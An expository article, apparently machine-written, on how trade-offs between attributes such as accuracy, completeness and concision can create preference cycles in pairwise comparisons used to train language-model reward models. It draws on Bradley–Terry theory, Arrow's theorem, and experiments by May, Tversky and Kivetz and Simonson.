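# Preference cycles from trade-offs between attributes when comparing language model responses

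## Pairwise comparisons, attributes and preference cycles

A preference cycle is a set of pairwise preferences that loops. For example, someone comparing three answers to the same question two at a time might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking of the three answers agrees with all of those preferences. Economists and philosophers also call such preferences intransitive. Developers of AI assistants collect many pairwise comparisons, and the standard way to train on them starts by giving each answer a single score.

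Cycles are possible because answers differ in several respects at once. One answer may be more accurate, another more comprehensive, and a third shorter. Whether these trade-offs produce a cycle depends on the rule the rater uses to settle them.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's judgments when nobody can write a formula for good behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring the objective from qualitative feedback, such as which of two behaviours is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic three-step pipeline for language models.

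Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons of its responses. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and a rater marks which is better, often on a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Some scales have an even number of points, which rules out ties. Developers commonly discard the grades and keep only the winner. The rater may be a paid worker, a user of the product, or another language model, called an LLM judge.

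These labels train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Training pushes the number for the chosen response above the number for the rejected one. The trained reward model scores each response independently of any other.

In the last step, the assistant (the "policy") writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. To keep the policy close to its starting point, developers maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the original one. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes imitation of good answers and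 reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Lambert thinks preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Raters probably face the most trade-offs when judging these qualities.

How preference data is collected limits which cycles can appear in it. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI derived the pairs from those rankings. Pairs from a single ranking cannot form a cycle because they inherit its order. The same is true of pairs derived from one rater's scores on a 1–5 scale. A dataset with only two responses per prompt cannot contain a cycle either. Detecting a three-response cycle in one rater's preferences requires that rater to compare all three pairs separately.

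### Attributes

An attribute is one respect in which a response can be better or worse than another. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset from NVIDIA, raters scored each response for overall helpfulness and for four narrower qualities: correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The guidelines defined correctness as both containing no mistakes and covering everything in the instruction. This combines two attributes, accuracy and completeness, and a more complete answer can be less accurate because a longer answer has more room for error.

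In the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), overall helpfulness correlated at 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. Trade-offs can still matter despite the high figure for correctness, because a correlation across all responses mostly reflects the contrast between right and wrong answers. When two responses are both right, raters have to choose between them on other grounds. The coherence figure is low partly because nearly all the responses were coherent, so coherence ratings varied little. The correlation for verbosity would also be near zero if raters wanted length on some prompts and brevity on others.

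### What can cycle

For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the preference probability P(A ≻ B) is the chance that a comparison favours A. Without ties, P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ A) add up to 1, and A "beats" B when P(A ≻ B) is above one half. Preferences are transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A preference cycle violates transitivity, and the smallest possible cycle, among three responses, is called a circular triad. These definitions apply to a single prompt, so a rater who prefers a short answer to one question and a long answer to another does not have a preference cycle.

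The chance in that definition can run over one rater's repeated judgments or over many raters, and this matters for what a cycle means.

A single person may hold cyclic preferences firmly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) retells Schumm's 1987 example of a buyer choosing between three boxes, each containing a red, a green and a blue Christmas ornament. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive and the other colours are equally good. She prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. She has made no mistake and would give the same answers tomorrow. The oddity is in how she compares balls of the same colour. She likes the red ball in box 1 more than the one in box 2, yet finds both equal to the one in box 3.

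Many theorists regard cyclic preferences as irrational. Their best-known argument is the money pump, in which a stamp collector with cyclic preferences pays ten cents for each swap until she has her original stamp back and less money. The argument works only if she will always pay something for the next swap, however much she has already lost. A simpler objection is that cyclic preferences don't determine which option to pick from the full set. This objection is harder to dismiss for a language model, which has to produce some response.

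Noise can also produce cycles in a rater's choices. Suppose a rater ranks A above B and B above C, but sometimes chooses wrongly through inattention, picking A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and A over C four times in five. If the errors are independent, judging each pair once gives the loop A over B, B over C, C over A with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 4/45. The opposite loop has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5, which is also 4/45. About 18% of single passes through the three pairs therefore contain a circular triad, although the preference probabilities contain none.

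A group's majority preferences can form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle, even when no member's preferences do. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the Condorcet paradox in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. If one third of the raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

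The same three numbers could also describe one inconsistent person, and the two cases cannot be distinguished from a table of pairwise percentages. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) distinguishes studies in which every judge makes all the comparisons from studies in which a different judge makes each one. Only the first kind shows an individual's pattern. For language models, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that the mix of annotators' tastes cannot be identified from pairwise choices alone, and that recovering it requires rankings of three or more responses.

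### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn comparisons into scores, developers need a formula that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo first set out in the 1920s in work on chess and which Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic curve. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training a reward model means choosing its parameters to minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected pairs, which is the same as making the observed choices as probable as possible.

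The model assumes that each response has one fixed strength, whichever response it is compared with. Its predictions depend only on the difference between two strengths, so adding 10 to every strength changes none of them. Cattelan points out that two people can therefore make identical comparisons even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, they must be 4 to 1 for A over C. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that the model follows from this requirement. Equivalently, a loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) must be exactly as probable as its reverse. The noisy rater above meets this requirement, with a probability of 4/45 in each direction.

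This is a stronger condition than the absence of cycles. Suppose a rater picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each 60% of the time. There is no cycle, since the order A, B, C agrees with every majority. But the odds of 1.5 to 1 on the first two pairs multiply to 2.25 to 1, so Bradley–Terry requires about 69% on the last pair, and no scores reproduce all three percentages. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry scores fit perfectly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed chain of comparisons. A cycle never meets this condition, because its log-odds are all positive. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise shows that no Bradley–Terry model can put all three probabilities in a three-response cycle above one half. Developers fit the model anyway, and the resulting scores are a compromise between the conflicting comparisons.

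### When scores exist

A weaker requirement than Bradley–Terry's is that the preferred response in each pair get the higher score, regardless of the percentages. For finitely many responses without ties, such scores exist exactly when there is no preference cycle.

No scores can match preferences that contain a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. The same argument applies to longer cycles.

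Conversely, suppose there is no cycle. We start at any response and keep moving to one that beats the current response, as long as one exists. We can never return to a response we have already visited, because that would close a cycle. Since there are finitely many responses, we eventually reach one that nothing beats. There are no ties, so this response beats all the others. We give it the highest score, set it aside, and repeat the search among the rest for the next-highest score. Each response beats every response with a lower score, so the scores agree with every pairwise comparison.

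Liu and colleagues prove this for reward models and majority preferences. Their result assumes nothing about the size of the gaps, so it covers every scalar reward model, including Bradley–Terry. They also assume that each individual has a strict ranking, so in their setting cycles come only from combining different people's preferences. The theorem does not need that assumption because it uses only the direction of each preference, so it also holds for a single rater whose preferences form a cycle.

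Liu and colleagues also show that it is enough to look for circular triads. If the shortest cycle has four or more members, then A beats B, B beats the next member, and so on round to Z, which beats A. If Z also beat B, leaving out A would give a shorter cycle, which is a contradiction. So B beats Z, and A, B and Z form a circular triad.

The condition about ties matters if tied responses must get equal scores. For example, A may beat B while both tie with C. There is no cycle, but r(A) and r(B) would both have to equal r(C), so r(A) could not be higher than r(B).

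### Why fixed weights cannot produce a cycle

The most obvious way to handle several attributes is to add up their weighted scores. The rater scores each response on each attribute, multiplies each score by a weight for how much that attribute matters, and prefers the response with the larger total. In a made-up example, the weights are 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for completeness and 0.2 for concision.

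| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Concision | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.9 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.8 |

Each response is best on one attribute and worst on another, so every comparison involves a trade-off. There is still no cycle, and no other fixed weights would create one, because the weighted total gives each response a single score and preferences based on a single score cannot form a cycle. A leads B by 0.4, B leads C by 0.1, and C trails A by 0.5. A cycle would require all three differences to be positive, which is impossible because they always sum to zero.

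The argument also does not depend on simple addition. A rater may have an ideal length in mind and penalise answers that are longer or shorter, or may treat a factual error as far worse than any amount of padding. Cycles are still impossible as long as the rater can value each response without looking at the other. Systematic bias does not cause cycles either, though it may be undesirable in a reward model. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* notes that a systematic preference for concise answers or familiar formats is compatible with Bradley–Terry scores.

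Trade-offs alone are not enough to produce a cycle. If one appears, either the rater is using some rule other than a weighted sum, the weights change from pair to pair, the choices contain errors, or the data combine several raters' choices. To illustrate changing weights with the table, suppose the rater uses the original weights to compare A with B and B with C, so that A beats B and B beats C. When the rater compares C with A, C's fuller coverage draws attention to completeness, and the weights shift to 0.2 for accuracy, 0.5 for completeness and 0.3 for concision. C now scores 3.3 and A scores 2.9, so C beats A and completes the cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* says that human preferences cycle because different attributes dominate different comparisons.

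## Choosing the response that wins on most attributes

A rater who cannot say how much accuracy a shorter answer is worth can instead count the attributes on which each response is better. Under this majority-of-attributes rule, the rater prefers the response with the higher count, whatever the size of each difference. The scores in the table above produce a cycle under this rule, although they cannot produce one under any fixed weights. A beats B on accuracy and completeness, B beats C on accuracy and concision, and C beats A on completeness and concision.

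The rule uses only the order of the responses on each attribute, so an example needs no scores. Suppose a user asks about the side effects of a medicine. Response A makes no mistakes but leaves out several effects. Response B is long, covers nearly every effect, and gets one detail wrong. Response C is a bare list that is shorter than A and covers more effects, but it contains several mistakes.

| Attribute | Best | Middle | Worst |
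|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Completeness | B | C | A |
| Concision | C | A | B |

A beats B because it is more accurate and shorter. B beats C because it is more accurate and more complete. C beats A because it is more complete and shorter. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) calls choosing the option that wins on most attributes the "best two-out-of-three rule" and gives the example of judging a robot by its position, speed and stability.

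Writing each attribute's vote as +1 or −1 shows where the cycle comes from. Accuracy contributes +1 for A over B, +1 for B over C and −1 for C over A, which adds up to +1 around the loop. Completeness and concision also add up to +1 each, so the total is 3, split evenly into a margin of one vote in each of the three comparisons. A weighted sum can't produce a cycle, because each attribute contributes the difference between two scores, and those differences add up to zero around any loop.

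Weighting the attributes unequally doesn't remove the cycle unless one attribute outweighs all the others together. If accuracy has a weight of 0.45, completeness 0.35 and concision 0.20, any two attributes still outweigh the third, so every comparison has the same result as with equal weights. If accuracy has more than half the total weight, the cycle disappears, but accuracy alone decides every comparison in which the responses differ on it.

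Cycles can also occur under a stricter standard. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, consider someone who chooses an option only if it is better on at least eleven of twelve attributes. Twelve options can form a cycle under this rule. If each attribute ranks them in the same circular order but starts at a different option, each option beats the next on eleven attributes, and the last beats the first on eleven. No single attribute's ranking can agree with every step of a cycle, so in a cycle of m responses at least one step holds on at most (m − 1)/m of the attributes. A rater who requires more than two thirds of the attributes will never form a cycle of three responses, but may form a longer one and will often have no preference between two responses.

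### May's marriage partners

In the classic experiment on this rule, May (1954) asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time (*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*).

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
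| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

The candidates' rankings have the same structure as those of the three responses above. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C on intelligence, B, C, A on looks, and C, A, B on wealth. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report that 17 students had cyclic preferences and 45 had transitive ones, and Fishburn gives the same counts in *Nontransitive Preferences*. All 17 preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, which is the cycle that results from choosing the candidate who wins on more attributes in each pair. May concluded that these students were using the majority rule.

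Most of the students, 45 in all, had transitive preferences. Of these, 21 ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent. They may have considered only intelligence, or they may have weighed all three attributes and given intelligence the most weight.

The shared direction of the 17 cycles is weaker evidence than it seems, because occasional slips could also produce it. If a student goes by intelligence alone but slips once, a slip between A and B, or between B and C, gives another consistent ranking. A slip between A and C gives the cycle that the 17 students showed, while the opposite cycle takes two slips. A student who goes by looks alone or by wealth alone can also produce that cycle with one slip, but needs two for the opposite. If every choice has a 10% chance of a slip, all these students are nine times as likely to show that cycle as its opposite.

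Even so, slips at the same rate on every pair are unlikely to explain so many cycles. If students slip on 10% of choices, the chance of the majority cycle is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%, which would be five of the 62 students. The chance peaks at 4/27, or about nine students, when students slip on one choice in three. At that rate we would also expect four or five students to show the opposite cycle. The counts therefore favour May's explanation, but each student gave only one pattern, so we cannot tell whether they would choose the same way again.

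Testing for that requires repeated choices. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) looks for violations of weak stochastic transitivity, which is transitivity defined through preference probabilities. He lists seven earlier studies that found no significant violation, including May's experiment and a 1958 study by Davis. More recently, in *Transitive Mate Preferences*, Wang, He and He had participants choose repeatedly between potential romantic partners, and models with transitive preferences fitted the choices better than models without them.

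### Attributes in place of voters

May also argued on theoretical grounds that cycles should be expected when people's preferences rest on numerous criteria. He treated one person's criteria like the voters in an election, so that he could apply a theorem about voting that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. He concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot represent people's preferences even approximately.

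Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, set out the theorem with evaluation metrics as the voters. For responses, it concerns methods that combine rankings on two or more attributes into one overall ranking of three or more responses. No such method can meet all four of these conditions:

- It produces an overall ranking, without cycles, for every possible combination of attribute rankings.
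- A response that is better than another on every attribute ranks above it.
- The order of two responses depends only on how they compare with each other on each attribute, and not on any third response.
- No single attribute always decides.

Counting attributes meets the last three conditions, so it must fail the first. A rater who sees only two responses at a time cannot easily violate the third condition, because the rater cannot see the others.

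Averaging each response's ranks would avoid cycles, but it breaks the third condition. Gordienko and colleagues show this by averaging language models' ranks for accuracy, speed and output length on a test of world history. Claude 3 Opus came out ahead of GPT-3.5. When they added Llama 2 to the comparison, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus, although neither model's measurements had changed.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to a weighted total of scores, because the total depends on how much the responses differ on each attribute as well as how they rank. A rater who can judge the sizes of these differences can therefore avoid cycles by comparing totals, but a rater who has only rankings cannot use this method.

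### How often counting produces a cycle

Suppose three attributes rank responses A, B and C independently, with all six orders equally likely on each attribute. This gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations. For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, each winner must rank higher on at least two attributes, so the cycle needs at least six wins in total. No single ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so each attribute can contribute at most two of these wins, and three attributes at most six. Each attribute must therefore contribute exactly two wins, and each winner must rank higher on exactly two attributes.

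The orders that agree with two steps are ABC, BCA and CAB, and each disagrees with a different step. The cycle therefore occurs only when each of these orders appears on one attribute. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign the orders to the attributes, and another 6 ways to produce the opposite cycle. The chance of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6%.

This derivation also shows that in every comparison in such a cycle, the preferred response wins on two attributes and loses on one. If one response is better than another on all three attributes, no third response can form a cycle with them.

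With five attributes, the chance of a cycle rises to 6.9%. As the number of attributes grows, the chance approaches 8.77%, according to Wikipedia's *Condorcet paradox*, which covers the equivalent problem of voters choosing between candidates.

We can derive the limit from the correlation ρ between A's margin over B and its margin over C. A's margin over B is the number of attributes on which A is better minus the number on which it is worse, and its margin over C is defined the same way. On any one attribute, A ranks first or last with probability 2/3, so it either beats both B and C or loses to both. It ranks in the middle with probability 1/3, so it beats one and loses to the other. Therefore ρ = 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

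With many attributes the margins are approximately normally distributed, and the chance that A beats both B and C is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). At most one response can beat both of the others, and if none does, there is a cycle. Adding up the chances for the three responses and subtracting from 1 gives

P(cycle) = 1/4 − 3 arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

The probability of a cycle among three responses A, B and C depends on ρ, the correlation between A's margin over B and its margin over C. It is 25% at ρ = 0, the same as deciding each comparison by a coin flip, 8.8% at ρ = 1/3, and zero at ρ = 1/2. Comparing weighted totals of scores gives ρ = 1/2 when the responses' totals are independent and equally variable, because A's total contributes half the variance of each margin. Counting the attributes each response wins discards the sizes of the differences, which lowers ρ to 1/3 and makes cycles possible.

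Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, prove a related result for tournaments in which the chance of winning depends on both competitors' traits. They measure cyclic competition by the part of the log-odds that no set of ratings can explain. If traits are drawn independently from the same distribution, the expected cyclic part shrinks as the correlation between a competitor's performances against two different opponents increases. Competition is therefore closer to a ranking when performance depends less on the opponent. They also find that cyclic competition increases with the number of pairs that could compete.

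Their theorem does not address correlation between traits, so the effect of correlation between response attributes needs a separate calculation. If the accuracy and completeness orders are always the same, the response that is better on both wins every comparison, whatever its concision, and there is no cycle. If the completeness order is set equal to the accuracy order half the time and drawn independently otherwise, the chance of a cycle halves, from 5.6% to 2.8%.

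Cycles also can't occur when two of the three attributes always favor opposite responses. If the more complete response is always longer, for example, one response wins on completeness and the other on concision, so the more accurate response wins overall. The cycle in the side-effects example depends on C being both shorter and more complete than A, which breaks this pattern. Cycles should therefore be rarer when the responses differ mainly in how much they include.

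### Cycles among benchmark metrics

Gordienko and colleagues looked for majority cycles in real measurements of whole models rather than individual responses. Their main data come from HELM, an evaluation framework that recorded the accuracy, running time and output length of 23 language models on MMLU, a set of test questions in 57 subjects. They treated each metric as one vote.

On formal logic, three older models show the same pattern as responses A, B and C. GPT-4 was the most accurate at 65%, followed by Qwen1.5 at 49% and GPT-3.5 at 40%. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest output, followed by GPT-4 and then Qwen1.5. GPT-4 therefore beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length.

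Gordienko and colleagues searched over sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. A subject is included in the 51 if the search found at least one cycle in it, so this figure doesn't measure how often cycles occur. The 22 models with complete data form 1,540 groups of three, so even a rare pattern would probably turn up in most subjects.

They also report how often the majority preferences were transitive, using 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics. Across all subjects and combinations, 93.65% of cases were transitive, compared with 66.64% when the rankings were random. The result depended heavily on the metrics, as the figures for sets of exactly three show:

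| Metrics used | Transitive cases |
|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 100% |
| Two accuracy metrics, one efficiency metric | 99.94% |
| One accuracy metric, two efficiency metrics | 80.84% |

This fits the calculation above. The accuracy metrics check the same answers in slightly different ways, so they nearly always agree, and two of them can outvote an efficiency metric. With only one accuracy metric, about 19% of cases contain a cycle. That is well above 5.6%, but some of the sets had four or five models, which gives more chances for a cycle.

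Metrics can disagree strongly without producing a cycle. On questions about human aging, the most accurate of three models was the slowest and gave the longest output, and each metric ranked a different model first. Yet one of the two GPT-4 versions beat each of the other models on two of the three metrics. Gordienko and colleagues explain such cases with a condition called single-peakedness, which Duncan Black used in 1948 to show when majority voting gives a consistent ranking. The condition holds if the models can be placed on a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side.

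With three options, this condition means at least one option is never ranked last. The GPT-4 version that won on human aging was never last, and it sits in the middle of the line. In the side-effects example, A is last on completeness, B on concision and C on accuracy, so no such line exists. If three responses differ along a single scale, such as from brief to exhaustive, and each attribute has one best point on that scale, choosing the winner of each pair by a majority of an odd number of attributes cannot produce a cycle.

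### Whether the rater is making a mistake

*Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* (Fishburn, 1991) describes a long dispute over cyclic preferences. Fishburn believes that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings, while other researchers often attribute the cycles to faulty experiments, careless choices or poor judgment.

In *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, Nurmi supports this view by arguing that a person may prefer A to B for different reasons than they prefer B to C. Nurmi's example ranks three universities on publications, teaching and external impact, with the same pattern of rankings as in the side-effects example. If the three criteria matter about equally, Nurmi considers it natural to prefer whichever university in a pair is better on most of them, which produces a cycle. Nurmi agrees with May that whether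 preferences are transitive is an empirical question, but goes further and denies that rationality always requires transitivity.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit offer a more limited defence. They compare simple rules, such as counting the attributes on which each option wins, to rounding in arithmetic. Counting is easier than valuing each option separately, and it usually gives a sensible answer. If one option is better on eleven of twelve equally important attributes, and the chooser knows only which option is better on each, not by how much, it is very tempting to conclude that this option is better overall. Using the rule is rational if the effort it saves is worth the occasional inconsistency.

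This defence is stronger for raters who know only how the responses rank on each attribute, and who consider the attributes equally important, than for raters who have scores and weights. In the table of scores in the previous section, C beats A by one point on completeness and one on concision, but loses by two on accuracy. With the original weights, A is better overall, so a rater who holds those weights and prefers C because it wins on two attributes contradicts their own standards. A rater with only the rankings can prefer C for the same reason without contradicting themselves.

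The usual objection to cyclic preferences is that other people can exploit them. Besides the money pump, Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe how whoever sets the order of comparisons can choose the winner. Suppose the rater eliminates the losing response after each comparison. Comparing A with C first makes B win, because C beats A and then B beats C. Starting with a different pair makes A or C win instead.

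Bar-Hillel and Margalit reply that the money pump fails when an option's value depends on the option it is compared with. In their example, runner A beats B in 55% of races, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 65%. Someone who has bet on A against B will not pay to switch the bet to C, because C is not in the race. The bettor might pay to replace B with C and then bet on C, since that raises the chance of winning from 55% to 65%. But no other race offers better odds, so the payments stop. The bettor is right to choose the likelier winner of each pair, even though these choices form a cycle.

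Cyclic preferences between responses are harder to defend in this way. The user receives the chosen response, and its accuracy and completeness do not depend on which response the rater rejected. Bar-Hillel and Margalit make a similar point about choosing a pie, where the pleasure depends mainly on how the chosen pie tastes. They also note that people can trade one attribute off against another, and are more inclined to do so when they notice a cycle in their preferences and want to escape it. A rater who judges each pair separately may never notice such a cycle.

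## Rules that ignore small differences

Counting attributes can produce a cycle only when there are at least three. Other rules, including some that seem more careful, can produce one with only two. Suppose an annotation guideline tells raters to choose the more accurate response, or the shorter one if accuracy is about the same. A rater scores accuracy from 0 to 10 and treats a gap of less than two points as "about the same".

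| Response | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 400 words |
| 2 | 6 | 250 words |
| 3 | 5 | 100 words |

Response 2 beats response 1 because it is shorter and the one-point gap in accuracy is too small to count. Response 3 beats response 2 for the same reason. But response 1 is two points more accurate than response 3, so it beats response 3, which completes the cycle.

Tversky calls this threshold rule a lexicographic semiorder. It relaxes the strict lexicographic rule, which compares responses on the most important attribute and considers the next one only if they tie exactly. The strict rule can't produce a cycle, because it sorts responses the way a dictionary sorts words. But it also allows no trade-offs, so a tiny advantage on the first attribute outweighs any advantage on the second. In *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021) find this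 unreasonable mainly when differences are marginal.

A threshold fixes that problem and also makes sense when scores are unreliable. In Tversky's example, an employer cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ tests are imprecise. When two candidates' scores differ by three points or less, the employer therefore hires the more experienced one. Accuracy scores for responses are also imprecise, so the guideline's writer has a good reason to include the clause.

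Ignoring small differences causes trouble because they add up. Tversky describes a car buyer who starts with the basic model at $2,089 and adds power steering, which brings the price to $2,167. The extra cost seems negligible, and so does the cost of each later accessory. The buyer ends up with a $2,593 car, compares it with the basic model, and decides that the accessories are not worth $504.

### When the threshold rule produces a cycle

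With two attributes, the threshold rule can produce only one kind of three-response cycle. If the most and least accurate responses are less than two points apart, length decides every comparison and there is no cycle. Otherwise the most accurate response beats the least accurate, so a cycle requires the least accurate to beat the middle one and the middle one to beat the most accurate. A less accurate response can win only if it is shorter and less than two points behind. The more accurate response must therefore be the longer one in every pair.

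Under the majority-of-attributes rule, three attributes cannot produce a cycle if two of them always favour opposite responses, but the threshold rule requires such opposition to produce one. Responses that are more accurate because they add qualifications and detail fit this pattern well.

We can calculate how often this happens if accuracy scores are independent and evenly spread over the scale, and the more accurate response is always longer. Let τ be the threshold as a fraction of the scale, and let g and h be the gaps between neighbouring scores. The gaps have joint density 6(1 − g − h). Integrating over the region where g and h are both below τ but their sum is at least τ gives, for τ up to one half,

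P(cycle) = 3τ² − 4τ³.

With a two-point threshold on a ten-point scale, the chance that three responses have accuracy scores that allow a cycle is 8.8%. This chance peaks at 25% when the threshold is half the scale. Only one of the six possible length orders completes the cycle, so if length is unrelated to accuracy, the 8.8% falls to 1.5%.

### The additive difference model

Tversky treats the threshold rule as an extreme case of a more general model. Let dᵢ be A's score on attribute i minus B's score. The rater prefers A to B when

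φ₁(d₁) + φ₂(d₂) + … + φₙ(dₙ) > 0.

Each φᵢ is a continuous, increasing function that converts a difference into an advantage or disadvantage, with φᵢ(−d) = −φᵢ(d). If every φᵢ is a straight line, the model is a weighted sum. If one φᵢ is nearly flat around zero and then rises steeply, the model approximates the threshold rule. If every φᵢ jumps almost immediately to +1 or −1, the model approximates counting attributes.

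In this model, the rater compares the two responses on one attribute at a time and then combines the results, instead of totalling each response separately. Tversky argues that this is often easier because the two scores being compared share a unit and the rater can ignore differences that roughly cancel. He expects people to total each option separately when they see the options one after another, and to compare them by attribute when the information comes one attribute at a time. A rating form where raters pick the more accurate response, then the clearer one, probably encourages them to compare by attribute.

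His theorem on when the model is transitive depends on the number of attributes:

- With one attribute, it is always transitive.
- With two attributes, it is transitive if and only if the two functions are the same apart from a change of unit, so that φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive t.
- With three or more attributes, it is transitive if and only if every function is a straight line.

The theorem is about the set of all possible options. If it rules out transitivity, some of those options form a cycle, but any particular three responses may still have a consistent order.

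With two attributes, a shared curve causes no cycles because it cancels out. A beats B when φ₂(td₁) > φ₂(−d₂). Since φ₂ is increasing, this is the same as td₁ + d₂ > 0, which is a weighted sum. The guideline above fails the condition because it discounts small differences in accuracy but not in length.

With three attributes, the curve no longer cancels. By the two-attribute result, all the functions must be the same function φ once we choose suitable units. Suppose X leads Y by a on accuracy and trails by a on concision, so they tie. Y leads Z by b on completeness and trails by b on concision, so they also tie. X then leads Z by a on accuracy and by b on completeness, and trails by a + b on concision. If ties are to carry over, X and Z must tie too, which requires

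φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(a + b).

An increasing function satisfies this for all a and b only if its graph is a straight line. If the left side is larger for some a and b, X beats Z. We can then improve Y slightly, and Z a little more than Y, so that Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X still beats Z. If the left side is smaller, similar adjustments produce the opposite cycle.

In the first section's table, response A scored 4, 3 and 2 for accuracy, completeness and concision, B scored 3, 2 and 4, and C scored 2, 4 and 3. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the totals are 3.1 for A, 3.0 for B and 2.9 for C. If the rater instead takes the square root of each difference before weighting it, a two-point gap counts only 1.41 times as much as a one-point gap. A then beats B by 0.28, and B beats C by the same margin. C loses to A by two points on accuracy but wins by one point on each of the others, which gives 0.3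 + 0.3 − 0.4 × 1.41, or about 0.03. C therefore beats A, which creates a cycle.

Tversky extends the model to preference probabilities, so that a larger sum makes the rater more likely to choose A. With three or more attributes, a rater who fits this version and has no cycles must apply a straight-line function to each attribute difference. Such a rater also meets a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity. If the rater usually picks A over B and B over C, they pick A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices.

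### Weights that follow the largest difference

According to Tversky, most earlier explanations of cycles assumed that people switch attention from one attribute to another between choices and ignore some of the information each time. In his model, cycles can arise even when people use all the information.

The model can represent one form of shifting attention, in which the rater multiplies each attribute's usual weight by the size of the gap between the two responses on that attribute. This squares the gap, so the rater is using a curve that exaggerates large differences. When the rater compares A with B, accuracy and completeness contribute 0.4 and 0.3 in A's favour, but the two-point gap in concision contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 in B's favour, so B wins. C beats B because of the two-point gap in completeness, and A beats C because of the two-point gap in accuracy.

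This cycle runs in the opposite direction to the square-root cycle, although both use the same scores and usual weights. A rater who plays down large differences favours the response with several small advantages, while a rater drawn to whatever stands out favours the one with a single large advantage. A rater is certain to avoid cycles only if they do neither.

### Attributes that only some pairs share

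Weights can also shift because a rater can compare only some pairs on a given attribute. Kivetz and Simonson (2000) tested this in *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*, using products with missing information. One of their examples uses three health clubs.

| Club | Annual fee | Variety of machines | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $230 | average | not given |
| B | $420 | not given | 6 minutes |
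| C | not given | very good | 18 minutes |

Any two clubs share only one attribute. A is cheaper than B, B is closer than C, and C has a better range of machines than A. People who rely mainly on the shared attribute will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

In three studies, participants compared all three pairs from a set of three portable computers, yogurts or cordless phones with the same structure. These comparisons were mixed in with unrelated questions. The predicted cycle appeared for 28% of the 94 people who compared computers, 14% of the 142 who compared yogurts, and 12% of the 131 who compared phones. Only two people across the three studies showed the opposite cycle. As with May's students, occasional slips at an equal rate on every pair could produce the predicted cycle at most 15% of the time, so they explain the computer result poorly.

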